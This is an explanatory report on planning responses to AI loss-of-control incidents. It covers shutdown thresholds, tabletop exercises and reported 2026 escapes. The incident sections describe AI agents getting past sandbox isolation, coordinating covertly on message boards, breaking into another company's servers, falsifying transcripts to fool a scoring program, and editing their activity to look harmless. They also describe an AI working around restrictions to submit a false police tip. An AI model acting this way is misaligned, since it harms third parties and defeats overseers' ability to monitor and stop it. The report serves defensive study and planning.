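Class 2 measures would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water. Gruetzemacher reserves them for cases where humanity is about to lose control of its future, and requires very confident verification and approval from the highest political level. He generally opposes triggering them automatically, except when an incident has destroyed people's ability to organise a response. Power station staff might then need standing instructions for what to do if no orders reach them. But they might be unable to tell such an incident from an ordinary communications failure.

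### When a drastic measure is worth the harm

Gruetzemacher's rule is that the harm needed to justify a measure should roughly equal the harm the measure would do. If splitting up a country's networks would cost $50 billion, justifying it would take an incident on that scale.

He describes the threshold as an amount of damage that the incident must exceed, which could lead officials to wait until the damage had happened. Waiting would be a mistake, because a system that is quietly copying itself may do little visible harm until it is too late to stop it. It makes more sense to base the threshold on the harm that the measure would prevent.

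Officials also have to allow for the possibility that the alarm is false or the measure doesn't work. Let *p* be the probability that the incident is real, *r* the probability that the measure would stop it, *H* the harm this would prevent, and *C* the harm the measure would do. Acting is worthwhile on average if

*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ (*r* × *H*).

Suppose the network measure costs $50 billion and has a 50% chance of preventing $1 trillion of harm. It is then worth using if the probability of a real incident is above 10%, which is $50 billion ÷ (0.5 × $1 trillion).

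Even a good detector might not meet that standard, low as it may sound. Suppose that one in every 1,000 suspicious events is a real incident, and that a detector flags 99% of the real ones and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 events, it will flag 99 real incidents and 999 harmless ones, so an alarm has only a 9% chance of being real. If a second, equally accurate check with independent errors also flags the event, the chance rises to about 91%. Whether a shutdown is reasonable can therefore depend on verifying the alarm, even when the first detector is rarely wrong.

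By the same formula, if a Class 2 shutdown would kill 100 million people but had a 50% chance of saving 8 billion, the threshold would be an uncomfortably low 2.5%. Yet Gruetzemacher demands very high confidence. His caution is easier to understand given that acting at 2.5% would mean about 39 mistaken shutdowns for every justified one. The estimates of *r* and *H* would also be guesses, whereas the deaths from the shutdown would be nearly certain. But if officials wait for near certainty, they may act too late. The best option is probably to use a milder measure, if one is still available, to gain time for a second check.

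### Neutralisation before lifting the restrictions

After a successful containment, officials would face great pressure to reconnect everything. If a copy of the AI survived, they would have to contain it again, and Gruetzemacher points out that the AI could have learned from its first attempt.

Suppose a network shutdown costs $10 billion a day. Once the AI is contained, officials can reconnect at once or spend two more days searching for copies, which costs another $20 billion. If the AI comes back, they will need a new seven-day shutdown costing $70 billion. A search that found every copy would be cheaper if the chance of a return without it were above 20 ÷ 70, or about 29%. Counting the harm the returning AI might do would lower that threshold.

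Neutralisation after an accident may be simple. If a shared messaging service let agents coordinate dangerously, for example, closing that service might be enough. But an adversarial system could have prepared for the search. Gruetzemacher considers a system that has left parts of itself on consumer devices, ready to reassemble when the restrictions end. Searching data centres would not find those parts. A contained system might also still be running and try to deceive or persuade the people sent to remove it.

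He suggests saving hunter/killer AI and digital vermin, which Vermeer had assessed as ways to contain a rogue AI, for this later stage. They can't cut a system off from power or networks as quickly as people can, but they would have more time against an AI that is already contained. The doubts about controlling them still apply.

The surest method is to leave some restrictions in place permanently. Engineers could also swap one restriction for another, such as by disconnecting the networks before restoring power. People would then have light and refrigeration while the AI remained unable to coordinate. Replacing all the computers and network equipment would give almost complete confidence. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would go that far unless the damage had come close to threatening human survival, because a hidden AI would give no sign of its presence and the old equipment would still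 be usable.

He judges a recovery by whether people keep the ability to change course later, as well as by how quickly it restores services. He would consider a recovery inadequate if it left a small group with lasting emergency powers, even if electricity returned within a week.

### Two kinds of resilience

The first kind of resilience keeps recovery possible. Gruetzemacher proposes that experts list every condition people would need to regain control, then engineer each one so that intelligence alone cannot defeat it. One condition might be that robots stop working unless they regularly receive a coded authorisation from equipment under human control, with the check built into the hardware. Another might be that people can physically shut down any large power plant, and that restarting it requires two people on site.

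Defence measures have to assume that the attacker is an AI. A power company that has protected itself against criminals may have planned for attackers who get tired or can work on only a few targets at a time. The measures also include rules on equipment that a rogue system could misuse, such as machines for engineering biological material. These rules would help against terrorists too.

No one could guarantee that the list is complete, and a system needs only one condition that the experts missed. Gruetzemacher therefore wants the list to be a continuing project, but he does not know which organisation could manage it. Individual items can still be worthwhile even if the list is incomplete, because each one removes a way for an incident to become irreversible.

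The second kind makes the countermeasures survivable, which lowers *C* in the formula above. If food stores, backup power and medical supplies cut the cost of the network measure from $50 billion to $10 billion, the probability needed to justify it falls from 10% to 2%. Officials could then act earlier and on weaker evidence, and a mistake would do less harm.

Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but Gruetzemacher says no state has acted on their findings. The US Department of Homeland Security is responsible for this kind of preparation, but the public does not know whether its plans would work after a nationwide loss of infrastructure. This second kind of resilience is perhaps the easiest part of the framework to defend to a sceptic, because the same stores would also help after an earthquake or a war.

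### Detection and other countries

Gruetzemacher deliberately leaves out detection and verification. He argues that a response should still work when both are poor, and accepts that authorities might have to disrupt infrastructure without knowing exactly where the AI is. But poor detection makes the drastic measures much harder to justify, as the 9% figure above illustrates. Responders also can't choose between his two kinds of response without knowing whether they face an accident or an adversary, and he doesn't explain how they would find out.

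The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* fills part of this gap by proposing seven warning signs, including the covert pursuit of unwanted goals, manipulation of vulnerable people, and systematic deception. Researchers have already seen versions of this behaviour in laboratories, so officials would still need to decide how much of it counts as an emergency.

The other large omission is international coordination. Copies of an AI would probably cross borders, and Gruetzemacher says no single country could then manage the incident without getting other countries' cooperation or violating their sovereignty. Gomez and Machado argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that governments could design triggers to identify incidents that need a joint response. These triggers would work only if governments agreed on what counts as an incident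 and knew who would have what information at each stage.

Some of this can be done without a new treaty. Chatham House, a British research institute, points out that existing international organisations can activate their own crisis procedures without waiting for states to agree. The Financial Stability Board, for instance, could extend its arrangements for coordinating in a financial crisis to shocks caused by AI. This could help with a market crash, but the Board coordinates financial regulators and has no power to close a data centre.

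Countries are also preparing separately. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* reports that a Chinese standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025. In the United States, CNAS (2025) judged that the government's AI Action Plan was an ambitious start but left open who had the authority to do what. Two sensible national plans could still conflict, especially if one country planned to keep an incident secret while the other expected an immediate warning.

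### Advice from RAND and Apollo Research

In a 2025 study for RAND, Somani and colleagues looked at every step from detection to containment and set out separate tasks for governments and developers. Apollo Research's playbook, published four months later, focuses on what people let an AI do before anything goes wrong.

| | For governments and regulators | For companies that build or use AI |
|---|---|---|
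| Somani and colleagues | Agree on a definition of loss of control and how to detect it; track computing resources; consider mandatory incident reports; protect whistleblowers | Standardise the tests for warning signs; write escalation procedures and practise them; prepare fast, flexible containment measures |
| Apollo Research | Match legal duties to the severity of a loss of control; require checks on where and how people use AI; build the capacity to respond before advanced systems are in wide use | Avoid high-stakes uses where possible; give each system only the access and authority it needs; monitor it closely |

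The studies agree that nobody understands well enough which AI abilities would lead to a loss of control, but they propose different responses. Somani and colleagues want better tests. Apollo Research wants people to concentrate meanwhile on three things they can already control: where an AI works, what it can use to affect the world, and what it has permission to do. For example, an AI that books hospital appointments needs access to the calendar but not to the pharmacy's ordering system. A technician can remove its access to the ordering system without knowing how clever the AI is.

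Apollo Research expects commercial and military competition to wear these limits down. Society would then reach a "state of vulnerability", in which at least one system had enough ability and access to cause a loss of control if it had the wrong goals or simply malfunctioned. Since nobody can rule out malfunctions, a loss of control would happen eventually unless people kept preventing it. The playbook calls for holding society in "perennial suspension", where the danger persists but safeguards keep it from causing an incident.

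Whether a loss of control is inevitable depends on how the risk changes over time. If the risk stays at 1% a year, the chance of at least one loss of control reaches 50% after 69 years and keeps rising towards certainty. If safeguards improve enough to halve the risk every year, starting from 1%, the total chance never exceeds 2%. The argument for inevitability is therefore strong if a society stops improving its safeguards. It fails if the risk falls fast enough, although halving the risk every year while AI systems become more capable would be very difficult.

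Neither study contains a finished emergency plan. Apollo Research asks for plans that are broad and easy to carry out, but doesn't specify them. Somani and colleagues go further and tell developers to rehearse. A company would at least learn from a rehearsal whether the person with the authority to stop a model can be reached at night.

### What the AI companies are preparing for

Much of the contingency planning at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies concerns politics. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that senior executives thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. The attack might come from rogue agents that had escaped a company's test environment, or from a person misusing an available model.

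The planning includes worst-case scenarios, but its main focus is educating members of Congress. The executives expect that a disaster would turn the public against them and quickly bring new laws, and they want to influence those laws in advance. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI told her its teams run preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios and don't treat those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

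Briefing legislators before a crisis is sensible, because rushed laws are often bad. But a company could be well prepared for a congressional hearing and still have no rehearsed way to warn utilities, governments and its competitors that a model had escaped. OpenAI's technical preparations, such as Control Room and the plans for pausing training, deal with systems on its own computers. Gruetzemacher would count those as Class 0 measures. They are the most valuable measures if they work in time, but other people would have to handle the later stages.

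### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Smith and colleagues at RAND ran the Robot Insurgency exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each two-hour session needed no preparation. The players took the roles of the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

Seventeen of the 50 players were current or former government officials, seven of whom had held top-level posts, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth group had only officials, while the third had one official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior.

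In the first turn, the players learned that a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. It had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Similar attacks were being reported around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. The players had to advise the president on how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

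The second turn was set a week later. Investigators had confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack. The agents had since spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

Players in all four sessions wanted to shut down infected machines and protect critical infrastructure, but they doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, whether officials could switch off some without switching off all, or what the wider economic damage would be. Many machines belonged to private companies, and some came from foreign manufacturers, so officials would need help from these companies for any shutdown. Players in one session pointed out that the agents might have compromised the telephone and internet systems that officials would use to ask for it.

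The players also wanted a way to counterattack, and their suggestions ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care, and for a team that could analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they had in the second turn. They therefore put the most emphasis on what the government could prepare beforehand, including a detailed response plan.

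They disagreed about the public's role. Some wanted to ask civilians to help, perhaps even by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. The two groups that discussed this agreed only that the government would need to communicate well.

### Why attribution was decisive

The players' advice in the first turn depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also deter China from moving against Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

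The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time. Suppose officials think there is a 60% chance that China is responsible and a 40% chance that a rogue AI is. If they mobilise against China, there is a 40% chance that they will threaten the country whose help they most need while the AI continues to spread. Waiting for better evidence would also give a rogue AI more time.

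The players dealt with this partly by looking for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. This usefully adds to Gruetzemacher's framework, in which the response depends on the type of incident. A plan could begin with the measures that suit every explanation and leave the others until investigators know more.

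They also wanted faster ways of tracing an attack to its source, and a private line of communication with China set up before any crisis. The line would be much cheaper. It might also help with tracing, if each government could show the other evidence that it had not launched the attack, although a guilty government would also claim innocence.

### What a role-play can and cannot show

An exercise like this is a good way to expose missing preparations. When experienced officials ask for a list of vulnerable infrastructure and nobody knows where to find one, that is evidence of a gap, even though the attack is fictional. Smith and colleagues chose the method because games help people explore problems whose important factors are not yet known.

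The exercise cannot show how likely such an attack is, since the designers decided that it would happen. It also can't show whether the players' ideas would work, because nobody actually shut down a data centre or traced an agent, and no one played an AI trying to defeat the response. The players' pessimism about the second turn is also weak evidence, because the designers had already placed the agents all over the world.

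The finding about attribution also partly reflects the design. The designers withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn and asked the players to consider it, so the subject was bound to come up. The incompatibility of the players' preferred responses is more informative because the designers did not decide it in advance, and particularly because it recurred with different groups. However, all of the groups were advising an American president and took rivalry with China as their starting point.

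Three more recent exercises in Europe provide a partial check. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, an equally capable model with few safeguards became available for anyone to download.

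Without an agreed threshold for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They could not assess the model independently and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. The developer had received public money, so acting against the company would have meant admitting their own failure. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis.

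The European scenario involved human criminals rather than a rogue AI, and the officials came from different countries, yet they ran into some of the same problems as the American players. The lack of thresholds also matches what Somani and colleagues had found in companies' safety frameworks. These sources are not fully independent, because two researchers worked on both reports and the European sessions used the same RAND method. Still, the officials' difficulty in deciding when a crisis had begun is better evidence than an analyst's prediction of that difficulty.

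Smith and colleagues plan to repeat the Robot Insurgency scenario with changes. Some groups may be able to trace the attack quickly, and others may receive a prepared plan to criticise. If the groups that could trace the attack quickly still gave conflicting advice, the government would have less reason to spend heavily on faster tracing.

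## What the escapes of 2026 showed

In the European exercises, officials lost time debating whether they were facing a crisis. Staff at OpenAI had a similar problem with real AI agents in June 2026. An alert led them to a test in which agents that should have been working alone were leaving each other messages. The staff decided to let the test continue, and two weeks later the agents broke into another company's computers.

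That incident, a second escape at OpenAI in September and several smaller incidents at Anthropic are the closest thing yet to a trial of existing defences. Most of the evidence comes from the two companies, but some of it is believable because it embarrasses them.

### A hacking test with unsolvable tasks

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters, the flag, as proof. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and some may be impossible. The agents had no direct internet access, and OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it uses for customers because it wanted to see the models' full abilities.

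In July the agents got past their isolation, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its servers, took a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They then turned back to OpenAI's research computers and had administrator control of a cluster there by 19 July. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

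Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board in under a week. More than 50 agents found the board within a few hours of the first message, and about 700 of the 1,200 joined the attack on Hugging Face. When the agent that started the board was running out of computing budget, it handed its work to a successor with more (Axios, *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, 2026), so stopping one agent would not have stopped the project.

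Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Within hours the agents had worked out the correct flag for any task, but they assumed that the scoring program would also check whether they had found it honestly. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score.

### Warnings from late May

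OpenAI had several chances to step in before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, which staff traced to the hacking test and a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
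| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity crashed an internal service, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the known problems and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and regained internet access | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July |
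| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the test, and the next day connected it to Hugging Face |

In most of these failures, people had detected something. They saw the message board in May and again in June, but had difficulty deciding what it meant. That is harder than usual in a hacking test, because the agents are supposed to hack. A simple rule set in advance, such as pausing any test in which an agent reaches the internet without permission, would have spared the on-call staff that judgement. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run.

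Gruetzemacher warned against lifting restrictions before neutralisation is complete, and the clean-up in early July is a small example of this. OpenAI repaired the service, which also wiped the message board, but then restarted the tests with a model it had trained while the board existed. The repairs had fixed the damaged equipment but had not changed the model's behaviour, and a new board appeared a day later.

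OpenAI also learned of the intrusion after Hugging Face, the victim, did. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. By then the attack was over, though OpenAI had not stopped it. It wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish.

### Cleaning up

Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it regained control fairly quickly. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. They blocked the test from running anywhere in the company and began rebuilding the compromised cluster. Five days later, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the activity and locked away its weights. The agents depended on OpenAI's computers to run, so the company could stop them by stopping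 its own test.

Even so, staff missed things. By 23 July they had reported that every job using that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running. Agents from a different model had also found material left behind by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. If a company can overlook a model on its own machines, responders searching thousands of strangers' machines for hidden copies should expect to miss some too.

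### The monitors that were not running

OpenAI had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning and watch its actions, but it had not turned them on for this test. It says the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The alert would have come by about 10 July instead of 19 July.

This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One of the attackers described their actions in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized". But OpenAI refined its monitors during the investigation using what it learned from this incident, and the next one may look different. The independent investigation's scope also did not include confirming OpenAI's claims. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, which did not happen on 27 June.

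Monitors also need trustworthy records. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small passages that agents had falsified to try to fool the scoring program. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors see. That is reassuring and supports Babcock and colleagues' earlier advice to keep logs where the contained system can't alter them.

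The test also lacked a much simpler safeguard, the standard instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. In later experiments, OpenAI found that using them could reduce its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during this test more than a hundredfold. If the number of attackers had fallen in proportion, about 7 agents would have joined the attack instead of 700. They might have achieved far less, since the agents relied on pooling their work, though a few determined agents could still do damage. Leaving these safeguards off made sense for measuring ability, but it left isolation as almost the only protection.

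OpenAI concludes that safeguards for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must overlap and be independent of one another, and that nobody should assume any single one is fully robust. The July incident supports this, but it also shows that a company can lose the protection of independent layers without an opponent defeating them, because OpenAI was using only some of the layers it had available.

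### The September escape

A real incident tested OpenAI's new defences on 20 September. During training, a research model doing a search task on a stored copy of the web reached the live internet and contacted a public chatbot service. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

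When an OpenAI model escaped containment during training, monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, as Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reported. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours, long enough for a program with the right access to copy a large model's weights elsewhere. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reported the failed shutdown.

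OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested the system further. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The company later rebuilt its training environment and introduced Control Room, its central halt system.

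This was a much better result than July's. An incident that might once have gone unnoticed for days lasted less than three hours, and OpenAI accepted an expensive pause afterwards. But the off switch, which people tend to take for granted in a defence protocol, didn't work. OpenAI could have found the fault by rehearsing a shutdown.

### Anthropic and the false police tip

Anthropic's incidents were less spectacular. On 9 October, the company reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) describes one case in which Claude submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.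 Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The best-known case happened on 18 July. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in a form there saying it might have information about a killing. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable and said such cases "involve real victims, grieving families", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

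Filling in a web form is ordinary computer activity. This action was wrong because it sent false information to a real recipient, and a monitor that looks for break-ins would have been unlikely to flag that. A company with excellent defences against hacking could still miss this sort of incident for months.

Anthropic had also investigated earlier incidents in which Claude acted against real systems during hacking exercises. It judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers intended, but narrow. Each incident involved a single copy of Claude, which kept to the exercise and never tried to coordinate with other agents or hide evidence. When Anthropic altered one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, so mistaking the real world for a simulation can't be the whole explanation.

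Anthropic has since deployed a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test or unexpected internet access. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that when the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This removes the delay that hurt OpenAI in both its incidents, but the classifier will sometimes end harmless tasks.

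Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. An agent under test tried to get malicious code into a public software project by inventing people to vouch for it to a real maintainer. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The incident bears on the older worry about gatekeepers, though the gatekeeper here was a stranger who didn't know they were guarding anything.

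### Where the responses broke down

Different parts of the response failed in different incidents. People were slow to notice the Hugging Face attack and the police tip. In September they noticed quickly but were slow to stop the model. All the incidents were recoverable, and both companies rebuilt their defences afterwards.

A prompt response needs a detector that raises the alarm, people or software that treat it as serious, and a halt that works. Suppose a company's monitors flag 90% of escapes, 80% of those alerts get a proper response, and the halt works 90% of the time. It will then stop

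0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.65, or 65%

of escapes promptly. Perfect detection would raise this only to 72%. Leaving detection alone but raising the other two figures to 95% and 99%, which might take no more than clear rules and regular drills, would raise it to 85%.

This complicates the argument that Verma makes for the Institute for Security and Technology. She argues that companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace, and nobody can contain what they can't detect. The police tip strongly supports her argument. But in June OpenAI's staff could see the message board and let the test continue, and in September detection was the part that worked. An agent that writes down its plans in plain language is about as easy to monitor as an agent will ever be, so her argument may become stronger as models improve.

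### Were the agents rogue?

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, took the Hugging Face incident as proof that governments, researchers and the companies themselves are "completely unprepared". The investigation alarmed them nearly as much as the attack. OpenAI chose the investigators and decided which dates they could examine, leaving out the activity in May and the later attack on its own computers. The three researchers could not read everything in six days, so they relied heavily on AI, including one of the models involved in the incident.

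Wijk and colleagues are open about these limits. They took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, and they say they noted in the report wherever OpenAI removed something important to their conclusions. OpenAI also invited them back twice and gave them more data on request. Their counts of agents and messages are therefore fairly reliable. But Jackson and Ford are right that a company that wanted to hide more could have done so. Techdirt reported a further incident, in which OpenAI agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board, and said the company seemed to have known about it for months before it became public.

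The cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins was more cynical. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, he called OpenAI's announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". An AI company can benefit from advertising how powerful its models are, but it is harder to see the publicity value in admitting that staff found the message board two weeks before the attack and let the test continue.

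Others object to calling the agents "rogue". Techdirt considers the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and hides the real issues. The agents were trying to do well on a test, and Transformer compared them to a very dedicated student who would do anything to pass an exam. But Transformer also called the incident a textbook case of misalignment and loss of control, because the models did something their developers plainly did not want. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" is fair if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it means that the model had developed malicious goals of its own.

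Hobbhahn's distinction is the most useful one for planning a defence. Hugging Face had to replace the same credentials whatever the agents were trying to achieve, but motive matters more for what happens next. An agent pursuing only a good score has little reason to resist when the test ends, whereas one with longer-term goals might prepare for a shutdown.

The comparison with a student is also a little too comforting. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Others risked their own scores to gather information for everyone. But some agents recognised the hacking as unethical and refused to join, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. Agents in the same test, many running the same model, behaved very differently after reading the same messages, so it is risky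 to predict a group's behaviour from tests of single agents.

### How capable these systems were

None of these systems was in the overwhelming case, in which nothing would stop the AI. OpenAI and Anthropic regained control by ending tests, cancelling credentials and rebuilding computers, and nobody had to cut off a region's power or networks. Most of the incidents were probably closest to the weak case, because existing, ordinary safeguards might well have been enough if people had turned them on, acted on the alerts or checked that the shutdown worked. We can therefore learn a lot from the incidents about how organisations fail, but they provide very little evidence about whether any defence could hold a superintelligence.

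The known incidents also exclude any escape that nobody noticed. Suppose clumsy systems had escaped 20 times and people noticed 90% of those escapes, while careful systems had also escaped 20 times and people noticed only 10%. The public would know of 18 clumsy escapes and 2 careful ones, and might conclude that 90% of escaping systems are clumsy when the true figure is 50%. These numbers are invented, but the same bias makes the known incidents look easier to handle than the full set would.

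It is also unsafe to assume that the next incident will be of a similar size. Cotra, one of the three investigators, had expected to find a few agents that had broken out and were leaving each other notes. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she called the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last one people will get.

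## The case for building defences that may fail

The incidents of 2026 do not show whether any defence could contain a far more capable system, so people have to decide whether to build defences without knowing if they would work. The main argument for doing so is that a protocol can be worth building even if it often fails. Other arguments are that a protocol might bring benefits even if it never stops a rogue AI.

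### The expected-value argument

A protocol is most valuable against a system powerful enough to defeat ordinary safeguards but not the prepared defences. If a system defeats those defences too, people lose what they spent on the protocol but are otherwise no worse off than if they had not built it.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that an AI will make a hostile attempt to escape human control. Nobody knows the real figures, so all the numbers in this example are invented.

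| Case | Chance of this case | Attempt succeeds without a protocol | Attempt succeeds with a protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Intermediate | 30% | 80% | 40% |
| Overwhelming | 10% | 100% | 100% |

Without the protocol, the total risk is

0.05 × (0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.017, or 1.7%.

With it, the total risk is

0.05 × (0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.011, or 1.1%.

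This fairly poor protocol stops about a third of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but it still removes 0.6 percentage points of risk. The whole reduction comes from the intermediate case, where 0.05 × 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.006.

If the intermediate case has a 1% chance instead of 30%, the reduction shrinks to 0.02 percentage points, wherever the other 29 points go. A pessimist who adds them to the overwhelming case will put the total risk at about 2%, and an optimist who adds them to the weak case will put it at about 0.5%, but both should expect the protocol to achieve very little.

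A small reduction may still be worth paying for if the stakes are high. If a successful attempt would do $10 trillion of harm and the protocol costs $1 billion, the protocol breaks even when the chance of the intermediate case is

$1 billion ÷ (0.05 × 0.4 × $10 trillion) = 0.5%.

But this reasoning can justify almost anything. If the harm is human extinction, and someone values that at a thousand times as much, the break-even chance falls to 0.0005%, which a foolish plan can meet as easily as a sensible one. The calculation is more useful for comparing plans, such as finding which of two protocols removes more risk for the same money, because the value placed on the harm then matters much less.

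The example also leaves out harm that the protocol does by mistake, which is most likely in the weak case, where the protocol isn't needed. A 2% chance of a needless network shutdown costing $50 billion would add $1 billion to the expected cost, doubling it. This risk favours measures that are cheap to use and easy to reverse.

There is some reason to think the intermediate case is not extremely unlikely. If AI systems improve in steps, some may be too capable for ordinary safeguards but not yet for prepared ones. If crossing that gap took two years and companies produced a new model every three months, about eight generations of models would fall within it. It is possible that none of them would make a hostile attempt, and a sudden leap in ability could skip the gap. But someone who gives the intermediate case almost no chance should be able to explain why AI would pass through it so quickly,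 or never reach it.

### Containers that nobody builds

Containment can fail because nobody tries it. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, by Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, includes this possibility in a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident through the combinations of events that could cause it. Engineers use fault trees to study accidents at nuclear power stations.

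The accident here is a catastrophe caused by an AI that improves itself until it is a superintelligence. Six conditions must all hold for it to happen:

- It is possible for an AI to become a superintelligence in this way.
- Somebody builds an AI that can start the process.
- Containment fails.
- People fail to give the AI safe goals.
- The AI does not develop safe goals by itself.
- Nobody deters it from acting on its unsafe goals.

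Preventing any one of these would prevent the catastrophe. Containment of the superintelligence can fail because the system escapes from its container or because it never had one. Developers might leave out the container because they can't build one, expect it not to work, or want their system to gain power. Barrett and Baum suggest that review boards could require projects to have some form of containment.

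They did not put probabilities on the tree because many of them are highly uncertain, but invented ones show how its parts interact. Suppose there is a 50% chance that developers use no container, and an 80% chance that the system escapes if they do use one. The chance that containment fails is then

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, or 90%.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that an AI has no container and an 80% chance that it escapes if it has one. The total chance that it ends up uncontained is then 90%. Better engineering that cuts the chance of escape to 60% lowers the total to 80%. If review boards have already reduced the chance of having no container to 10%, the same engineering lowers the total from 82% to 64%, which is almost twice the improvement. Research on better containers is therefore worth more if developers are likely to use them.

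If a developer builds no containment because they are sure it would fail, the system will certainly be uncontained. If the real chance of escape from containment was 80%, the developer has given up a 20% chance of holding the system. Nobody would discover the mistake, because there would be no containment to test.

This argument is weaker against the kind of AI the fault tree describes, since a superintelligence that keeps improving itself might escape far more than 80% of the time. The six conditions may also affect one another. Developers who trust their container might be more willing to build a dangerous system, which would make the second condition more likely and the third less likely.

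### Delay and detection

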